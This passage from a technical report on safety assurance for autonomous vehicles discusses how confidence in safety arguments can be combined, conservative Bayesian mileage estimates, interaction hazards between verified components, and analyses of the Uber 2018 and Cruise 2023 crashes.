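With 99% confidence that the list is complete and the categories don't overlap, this falls to 89.6%. ScenicProver uses the same kind of average to combine proved and tested conditions.

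The 90.5% is the confidence that the system copes with whichever of these situations arises. The confidence that it copes with all of them can't exceed 80%, the figure for the weakest subclaim, and could be as low as 65% if the doubts never overlap. A safety case should therefore state which of the two its top claim means.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using the weighted sum when an argument divides a system into components. This would be a mistake for the braking car, because perception, control and brakes must all work. If confidence in the three were 99%, 99% and 60%, an equally weighted sum would be 86%, even though the car can't be more likely to stop than its brakes are to work.

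When every subclaim is necessary, the safe method is to add the doubts and subtract the total from 100%, with a minimum of zero. This gives the lower Fréchet bound on the confidence that all the subclaims are true, and ScenicProver uses the same arithmetic to compose contracts. If later subclaims build on earlier ones, the assessor can instead multiply the confidence in each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Bloomfield and Rushby do this for a published safety case for taking a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Developers must detect the attack within a day (48% confidence), update the safety case within five more days (81%) and take the system offline within one more day (56%). Multiplying these gives 21.8% confidence. Adding the doubts instead gives 115%, which leaves no confidence.

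The choice of formula can matter more than the inputs. The table applies six of them to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, using Bloomfield and Rushby's numbers:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough, doubts independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |
| Any one is enough, doubts overlap completely | highest of the three | 90% |
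| Each covers an equal share of situations | average | 85% |
| All are needed, each builds on the last | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| All are needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61.2% |
| All are needed, worst case | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 55% |

A small chance that a safety argument is wrong can account for most of a system's expected failures. Suppose a car crashes once per million hours if its safety argument is right, and 100 times per million hours if the argument is wrong. At 99.5% confidence in the argument, the expected rate is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 100, or about 1.5 crashes per million hours. At 89.5% confidence, the expected rate is about 11.4, of which 10.5 comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

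### Proof and testing as a two-part argument

Proof and testing seem to complement each other well because they rest on different assumptions. A proof depends on the specification being right, while a statistical test depends on its cases representing real use. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, the assessor has 10% doubt about each assumption, and the test results leave another 10% doubt even if the test's assumption is true. Alone, testing then gives 81% confidence and the proof gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the assumptions are independent. If the two assumptions are always wrong together, testing adds nothing to the proof's 90%.

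Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined the dependence in detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They built a belief network, which is a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows showing which depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each. Software can update the probability of every fact when evidence arrives. The claim they model is that a safety system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the emergencies in which it has to act. Engineers verify the system against its specification and test it using a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether each test succeeded. Littlewood and Wright made the model deliberately pessimistic by assuming that verification always succeeds if the specification is wrong, and that no test ever shows a failure if the oracle is wrong.

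In their most favourable example, verification alone leaves 12% doubt, as do 4,602 tests without a failure. Together they leave 4.5%, which is a large improvement but still more than the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the two doubts. Multiplying understates the doubt partly because the assessor was already about 80% confident before seeing any evidence. Each 12% includes that earlier confidence, so multiplying counts it twice.

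The example is also more favourable than it appears. The paper describes a positive association between a correct specification and a correct oracle, but the printed probabilities have a negative one. The oracle is wrong in 62% of cases when the specification is right, and in only 29% when the specification is wrong. One would expect the opposite, since testers often derive the oracle from the specification. Putting other associations into the paper's formula, without changing the overall chance of either error, gives these results:

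| When the specification is wrong, a wrong oracle is | Doubt with both parts |
|---|---|
| Less likely (as published) | 4.5% |
| Equally likely | 6.9% |
| More likely | 9.1% |

With the more realistic association in the last row, the second part removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which successful evidence makes an assessor less confident. In one, the assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor had expected a low but nonzero failure rate, with about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none suggests that the oracle may be missing failures, so confidence in the oracle drops from 99.4% to 53%. A wrong oracle makes a wrong specification more likely, which in turn makes a worse system more likely, so confidence in the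 system drops too. The simulator's automatic check in the handover study was an oracle of this kind, since it could miss a table leg that the robot had already dropped.

A second argument can also lower confidence. In another case, testing raises confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but a successful verification then lowers it to 96.7%. Among 100,000 systems that match the assessor's initial beliefs, about 34 have a wrong specification, and all of these pass verification. Of the rest, only about 970 are completely free of failures, and about 850 of those pass. Verification rejects almost all the remaining systems. Systems with a wrong specification therefore make up nearly 4% of those that pass, compared with 0.03% of the original 100,000. Testing can't rule most of them out, because in this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle.

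The second part can also add almost nothing. In another case, verification raises confidence from 59.1% to 67.018%, and successful testing then raises it only to 67.025%. Nearly all the doubt left after verification is about whether the specification is wrong, and if it is, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too.

Littlewood and Wright say that some of these inputs look unrealistic and take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The examples still show that Bloomfield and Rushby's lower bound on confidence from two methods can fail. They set the bound at the higher of the two methods' separate confidence figures, which assumes that the second method's result gives no reason to distrust the first. If verification succeeds where everyone expected it to fail, engineers should check the specification before they count the result as support.

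Bloomfield and Rushby recommend belief networks when subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, but mistakes in these networks are easy to overlook. In their own example, a faulty system has a 5% chance of passing its tests with a good oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one. They then report an overall chance of 33%, which is impossible because an average of 5% and 30% can't exceed 30%. They describe their inputs as invented, so no safety decision depends on them, but an assessor could easily miss the same kind of error in a network with 50 tables.

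### Belief that is not committed either way

A single probability doesn't distinguish an assessor who has strong evidence on both sides from one who has hardly any evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor show the difference by leaving part of their belief undecided. For example, an assessor might assign 70% to "the perception software meets its requirement", 10% to "it does not" and 20% to neither. The belief in the claim is then 70%, and its plausibility, which is everything not assigned against it, is 90%.

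The assessor needs a further rule to combine several sources. The original rule assumes the sources are independent, and researchers have proposed many alternatives that give different results. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory may be suitable for evaluating individual pieces of evidence, but not for the logical steps that connect claims.

### Can such numbers mislead?

Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, six of them based on Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches. For nine of the methods, they found examples that gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce.

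One example has 21 hazards, with formal verification as the evidence for 20 of them, and the method calculates a score of 0.801 for the claim that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one hazard from mostly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the method. They then kept the same evidence but described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, and the score fell to 0.079 even though the system was no more dangerous than before.

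In another method, confidence that the system is safe was 89.5% when confidence in the list of hazards was 85%. Reducing confidence in the list to 0.1% lowered the result only to 86.4%. A third method scores a list of hazards by asking questions such as whether someone independent checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. A list written by two engineers with a long record of incompetence could score very highly, because their record counts as information.

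Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach such calculations, because reviewers must first accept every subclaim as true, and nobody would accept one that the evidence contradicts. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim. With 90% confidence in the other subclaims, 85% confidence in the hazard list gives a result of 76.5%, and 0.1% confidence in the list gives 0.09%.

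This deals with the extreme examples but not the moderate ones. If 19 equally weighted subclaims have 99% confidence and one has 60%, the average is 97%. Reviewers might well accept a subclaim with 60% confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no cut-off. They concede that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many.

Averaging confidence across subclaims can give a different result when engineers divide the hazards differently. Two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if engineers split the first into ten subclaims at 95% each, the plain average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since each smaller piece of evidence would normally deserve less confidence. Weighting by risk also avoids the problem. If the ten new subclaims share the weight of the original one, the result stays at 72.5%.

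Neither reply addresses Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, that nobody has shown these methods work in practice. They found only one experiment, in which 31 master's students assessed parts of arguments. When the same student judged the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by about 0.6 to 1 point on a five-point scale. Graydon and Holloway want to know whether different assessors reach similar confidence figures, whether reasonable changes in an argument's layout leave the figure unchanged, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains no such tests. Their method is easier to check than most because anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but that doesn't show that the inputs are accurate.

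Avoiding numbers and relying on them both carry risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They also recall that before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

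They recommend using the figures mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. This requires less accuracy than deciding whether a car is safe enough to sell. Suppose confidence in perception, control and brakes is 80%, 85% and 90%. In the worst case, confidence in the whole car is 55%. Halving the doubt about perception raises it to 65%, while halving the doubt about the brakes raises it only to 60%. If both improvements cost the same, improving perception is the better investment, even if each of the three figures is off by a couple of points.

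## Combining verification results with operating experience

Engineers have usually proved, checked and simulated a good deal about a driverless car before it reaches public roads. The zero-failure formula does not include this evidence, so the required distance without a death is 275 million miles whether the braking controller comes with a proof or has never been tested. An assessor can use Bayes' theorem to include the earlier evidence through the prior, which is what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the road test.

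### Why a convenient prior can mislead

A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few people hold such detailed beliefs, so statisticians often choose a curve that makes the mathematics easy. This choice strongly affects the result when a test produces no failures, but hardly matters when it produces many, because the data then outweigh the prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, compare two standard priors. A uniform prior, which treats every death rate from zero to one per mile as equally likely, requires 275 million miles, within a mile of the zero-failure formula's result. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near zero, requires only about 176 million. Neither prior contains any information about the car, so the difference of about 100 million miles comes only from the shape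 of the prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. Any reduction has to come from actual knowledge, such as results from earlier vehicle programmes.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the number of tests required can depend on the prior. They consider software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and the claim that it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough to support the claim. They then keep only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one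 in 10,000. Among all priors that share these probabilities, the least favourable requires 46,861 failure-free tests. The uniform prior puts nearly all its probability on high failure rates, such as 10% or 50%, which a hundred tests can rule out. The least favourable prior concentrates that probability at about one failure in 4,200 demands, which takes far more tests to rule out.

### The worst prior that fits

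In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, after the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's protection software originally had to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, after a review found that this was enough given the plant's simpler backup system.

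Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the software fails on fewer than one in 2,000 demands (0.0005). In the worst case, the software always fails if the assessor is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.0105, or 21 times the claimed limit. After only 50 demands without a failure, that probability is at most 0.00057. It drops this much because software that always fails would have failed on the first demand.

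Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. The assessor states one belief: with confidence *t*, the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal *g*. The claim is that the rate is no higher than *p*, here the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. As long as nobody has died, the worst prior contains just two possibilities. The car's rate is exactly *g*, with probability *t*, or just above *p*, with probability 1 − *t*. After *n* miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives

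confidence in the claim = *t* exp(−*gn*) / [*t* exp(−*gn*) + (1 − *t*) exp(−*pn*)]

A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the mileage needed is the solution of

*t*/(1 − *t*) × exp((*p* − *g*)*n*) = 19

The first factor is the odds before the road test, and the second is how much the driving improves those odds. Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, so *g* is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. An assessor with *t* = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles, while one with *t* = 0.1 starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. The method requires more driving than the zero-failure formula if *t* is below about 49%.

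The comparison is loose because the formula's 95% is a confidence level and the assessor's 95% is a degree of belief. The 69 million miles only halve the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no driving. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from *t*, the assessor's confidence before the driving, and reviewers should examine its basis at least as closely as the mileage.

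The mileage rises quickly as the claim approaches the goal:

| Claimed death rate | Miles, *t* = 0.9 | Miles, *t* = 0.1 | Zero-failure formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 69 million | 476 million | 275 million |
| 10 times lower | 762 million | 5.2 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 90 times lower | 62 billion | 425 billion | 25 billion |
| 200 times lower | no mileage is enough | no mileage is enough | 55 billion |

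The last row follows because the assessor stated no belief about rates below *g*, so the worst prior puts all of *t* at *g* itself. If the car's rate is exactly *g*, a claim of a lower rate is false however far the car drives. The assessor could add a belief about a lower rate, but would need evidence for that too.

The worst prior also depends on the question. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a figure like 0.00057 to calculate the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, because that calculation has a different worst prior. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior from another question makes the result too optimistic.

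### What one death does

If the car has one fatal crash, the mileage needed to claim human-level safety with *t* = 0.9 rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The Clopper-Pearson method requires 435 million.

The difference arises because the worst prior changes after a death. An assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is *g* or lower has not ruled out rates far below *g*. Zhao and colleagues set a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since even perfect software can't prevent every tyre failure. If the car were that safe, a death within a billion miles would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the assessor's optimistic belief. If the death happens at 69 million miles, the confidence that the method guarantees drops from 95% to about two in a million.

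This makes the result sensitive to a number nobody can measure. Changing the floor by a factor of ten changes the required mileage by about 211 million miles. If the assessor could justify believing that the rate is close to *g*, rather than far below it, about 496 million miles would be enough. With two deaths and the original floor, the total is about 3 billion miles, 11 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. These totals also assume the company leaves the car unchanged after each crash.

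### Where the prior confidence can come from

One source of evidence is the operating record of earlier, similar systems that passed the same kind of verification. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses such records. If 29 such systems all turned out to be free of dangerous faults, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of systems built the same way are also free of them.

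A goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile means one death in 9.2 billion miles. Waymo's entire driverless mileage is about 3% of that, so nobody can yet know whether any earlier driverless car, as a whole, met the goal.

Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest basing *t* on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car when the main software makes a dangerous decision. If it contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse systems of this type, in which a complex channel works alongside one so simple that it is "possibly perfect". Multiplying the failure rates of the two channels would be wrong, because the same difficult situation might defeat both. But a perfect backup works in every situation, so the system can fail only if the main channel fails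 and the backup is imperfect:

probability of system failure ≤ probability that the main channel fails × probability that the backup is imperfect

This assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. If the main software mishandles one emergency in 10,000 and the assessor sees a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance of the system failing in an emergency is at most one in a million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in another paper on two-channel systems that the assessor's beliefs about the two figures can still be related, since evidence of careless engineering should raise both.

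A proof alone doesn't establish that the backup is perfect. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists the ways formal verification can go wrong and proposes weights for assessors. Bishop and colleagues think experts would still find it easier to judge whether a simple design is completely correct than whether a complex one has an extremely low failure rate.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the same idea to explain how the certification of aircraft software works. If *f* is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and *q* is its failure probability per flight if it has some, then

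probability of *n* flights without a failure = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks with every flight, while *f* stays constant. If verification justifies *f* = 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never fails dangerously in the fleet's lifetime. To estimate *f*, Rushby and colleagues propose counting systems that have never failed in service. They also suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given objective would ever fail because of the errors that objective is meant to prevent.

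Certifiers also want some protection in case the software has faults. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months of a small fleet's operation, and that those flights then become evidence for the next stage. For example, if *f* = 0.9 and there have been no failures so far, the chance of completing the same number of flights again without a failure is at least 97%, whatever *q* is, and the chance of completing ten times as many is at least 93%. Expanding a fleet in stages therefore carries less risk at each step than expanding it all at once.

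Zhao and colleagues advise against basing *t* on how rarely the safety driver takes over in road tests. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss real dangers, and they may pay less attention as the software improves. Developers also can't conclude from a falling takeover rate that the latest update was an improvement.

### A new city or a new software version

Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. Zhao and colleagues also have the assessor state how confident they are that B is no worse than A. If the assessor is 100% confident, all of A's miles count for B, which needs no further driving. At 99%, B needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, the formula gives about 177 million, which the paper reports as around 170 million. The same calculation applies if the car stays the same but moves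 to a new city.

The figure for 80% is higher than the 69 million miles needed to assess a car from scratch with *t* = 0.9, because the assessor has that 90% confidence only in version A and knows only that B is probably no worse. Repeating the verification on B, so that *t* applies to it directly, could save more than 100 million miles of driving.

Extra miles on the old version, A, can also reduce the driving that the new version, B, needs. With 99% confidence that B is at least as safe as A, B needs no driving of its own once A has covered about 93 million miles with a perfect record. Beyond about 14 billion miles, B would need some again because, in the worst case, such a record suggests that A is exceptionally safe, which makes it more likely that B is worse.

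Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a car that stays in one city from winter to summer. For each season, their assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. That inference may not hold, since summer might also bring more cyclists.

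The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper gives 84.4% confidence in this claim with no winter evidence, and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds little.

Both percentages appear too high. Without winter evidence, the one-version formula applies. It gives odds of 0.8/0.2 × exp(0.0009 × 200) = 4.79 to 1, or 82.7%. With 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that meets all the stated conditions gives 84.7%. On these figures, the winter driving adds at most 2 percentage points instead of 5.5.

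### What the log has to record

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let the main software proceed or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed, not how. If there are no failures, this missing detail does not change how much evidence the assessor needs.

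After a single failure, the number of correct decisions needed to restore confidence depends heavily on whether the log records the type of failure. In one example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a goal of 1.09 failures in 10 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one failure. Restoring the assessor's confidence to 95% takes about 10 billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't give the type of failure, and about 10 trillion if it does. At ten decisions per second, 10 trillion decisions would take one car roughly 32,000 years of driving.

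The assessor's belief that the monitor is good allows for one that sometimes intervenes needlessly but almost never misses a danger. If the recorded failure was a missed danger, it is strong evidence against such a monitor. If the type of failure is unknown, it could have been a needless intervention, so such a monitor remains plausible. The figure of 10 trillion correct decisions also depends on assuming that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Without a separate minimum for each type, no number of correct decisions restores the assessor's confidence.

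A vague log can therefore make a monitor look better than a detailed log would. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest result. Their numbers are illustrative, and they have not worked out how monitor failures translate into crashes.

### Tests that are not independent

The calculations so far treat every mile or decision as independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor express some doubt about this. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure, and the assessor wants 99% confidence in an upper bound on its failure rate. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the bound is about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor thinks beforehand that there is a 0.35% chance that failures tend to cluster, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

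In the worst case, that 0.35% is the belief that the software either passes every test or fails every test. Once such software passes the first test, the other 99,999 provide no information. Software that just meets the goal in this example, one failure in 100,000, has only a 37% chance of passing them all. Passing every test therefore raises the probability of the clustering explanation from 0.35% to more than the 1% of doubt that the assessor can accept.

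More tests without a failure eventually lower the assessor's confidence further, unless the software might have no faults, since fault-free software would also pass every test. This is another reason that a simple backup that engineers can prove correct is useful. For software that can't be fault-free, the assessor needs separate evidence that the tests were not all easy and that the test oracle would have detected a failure.

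## Hazards that arise between verified components

A backup system that engineers have proved correct can still fail to protect a car. The proof covers the backup's own software, but a crash may depend on what passes between the backup and everything else, such as a sensor reading or a braking command. These interaction hazards arise in at least four ways:

- **An assumption that nobody guarantees.** The proof about the braking car assumes a dry road, but no component detects ice.
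- **Shared timing or resources.** Suppose the camera software needs 60 milliseconds of computing time in every 100, and the controller needs 50. Each meets its deadline when engineers test it alone. On a shared processor they need 110, so one of them will be late.
- **A common cause of failure.** Heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser at the same moment, so the second sensor doesn't help when the car needs it.
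- **A requirement that belongs to no component.** Cruise control holds the car's speed and emergency braking stops the car. If both send commands at once, something has to choose between them, and neither component's requirements cover this.

### Two sensors in the rain

Suppose a car has two sensors, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that the sensors fail only in rain, and that it rains 10% of the time. To reach 1% overall, each sensor must fail during 10% of the rain. Even if the two are independent while it rains, the chance that both fail is

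0.1 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001

If two sensors each fail 1% of the time, treating their failures as independent gives an estimate that both fail together 0.01% of the time. But if they fail only in rain, it rains 10% of the time, and their failures are independent during rain, both fail together 0.1% of the time, ten times the estimate. In general, if each sensor fails a share *p* of the time, but only under a condition present for a share *r* of the time, both fail *p*²/*r* of the time. For the same *p*, the rarer the condition, the larger the factor by which the independent estimate is too low. If it rains only 2% of the time, each sensor fails during half of the rain, and both fail together 0.5% of the time, fifty times the independent estimate.

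A third sensor of the same kind also helps less than expected. For sensors that each fail 1% of the time, a third would make a total loss of sensing 100 times rarer if failures were independent, but only ten times rarer if all failures occurred in rain and it rained 10% of the time.

Separate tests of the two sensors won't reveal that rain can make both fail at once, because each test correctly reports a failure rate of 1%. Engineers have to record both sensors on the same drives, including drives in the rain. A probabilistic model checker calculates the right probability of both failing together if the model's state includes the weather. Without the weather, it calculates 0.01% from the same failure rates.

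### Where the bugs were in verified software

The best evidence on where verified software fails comes from servers, not robots. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. The team found 16 bugs:

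| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |

In one of the systems, the algorithm had been proved correct on the assumption that the network never loses or repeats a message. The programmers had connected it to UDP, an internet protocol that can do both. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old, and a single lost message could block every later update that depended on it. Robots also consist of programs that exchange messages, so a lost or repeated message could cause a controller to miss an obstacle.

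The proofs worked for the part they covered. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems, but found none. The bugs they did find were in components that typically have only a few hundred lines of code, so engineers can test them thoroughly. The team's testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but would probably detect a smaller share of new ones because the team designed the tools with these bugs in mind. The team also studied only three research prototypes and looked mainly at source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the verification tools.

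### Tempe, 2018

The next two cases are accidents in which neither car reported a broken component, so they show how working components can interact to cause an accident. The published investigations don't describe any formal verification of the cars' software.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety operator, who was looking at a phone. The investigators also reconstructed what the software did. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

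| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
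| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Whenever the software changed the woman's label, it discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually treated her as stationary until it had another position under the same label. If that label was vehicle or bicycle, it then predicted that she would follow her lane, as traffic normally does. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. The design also did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

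The car had time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 48 metres from the woman when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had programmed it to hold back the brakes for one second, because the company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. After that, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a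 gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. According to the police, the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Full braking starting 0.3 seconds after the software detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 19 mph.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies (a shared resource) and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two braking commands (a missing requirement). Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crossing with its own system. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the 43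 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian detection.

The design therefore relied on the operator staying alert, but nobody ensured this. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

Road testing alone was unlikely to find the fault, since Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. A model checker could have found it with a small model containing a person who walks across the road, Uber's rule for discarding positions, and a classifier that may change its label at any moment. The search would return a sequence much like the table above. If the modeller assumed that the software recognises a pedestrian at once and keeps that label, the fault would not appear. Static analysis for run-time errors would not report the fault, because the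 programmers discarded the positions on purpose.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes Uber made after the crash. The company moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority, removed the one-second delay, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, but weaker evidence about other crashes, because the engineers already knew what the software had to detect.

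### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its response, and the firm's report includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The dragging came about in four steps:

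1. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, so the tracking software had her position wrong.
2. The collision detector relied on that position and concluded that she had hit the side of the car.
3. After a frontal collision of this kind, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, its instructions were to pull over to the outermost lane.
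4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it tried to move further.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's separate timelines. The car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving again. The software never recognised that a person was underneath. The car stopped because her body made the wheels slip, which triggered a check for faulty motion. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

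The sources disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary says that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman cites a later passage of the same analysis, which says that braking immediately when she entered the car's lane would have prevented contact. The car was then 6.6 metres away and travelling at 18.4 mph. With a 0.3-second delay and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it would need 6.7 metres to stop, so whether it would have stopped in time depends on hundredths of a second. But when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the car did, the car was still about 23 metres from the point of the second impact and could have stopped in less than 10 metres, even at the gentler rate at which it actually braked. The published speeds therefore favour Koopman's reading.

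Almost five seconds before the car hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not consider that they might collide. Developers can easily fail to assign the requirement to consider such collisions to any component, because a planner can check every road user's path against the car's own without comparing the others' paths with each other.

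NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of its investigation, places the defect in a single component. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because the collision detection subsystem could make them pull over when they should stay still, and said the updated software would have kept the car in place. This is accurate about the repair, but the accident also depended on the tracking software, the map and the choice of response. The detector's design assumed an accurate position as input, but no component could guarantee one for a person too close to the car for the laser sensors to see.

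A model checker could have found the dragging by searching for a state in which the car moves with a person underneath. The model would have to allow the tracking software to report a wrong position after contact, and it would have to continue past the collision, because the hazard began afterward. Models of driving often treat a collision as the forbidden state and stop there. On a test track, engineers could have had the car run over a dummy lying low in front of it and watched what the car did next.

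### The power cut of December 2025

A more recent case involved no crash. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road.

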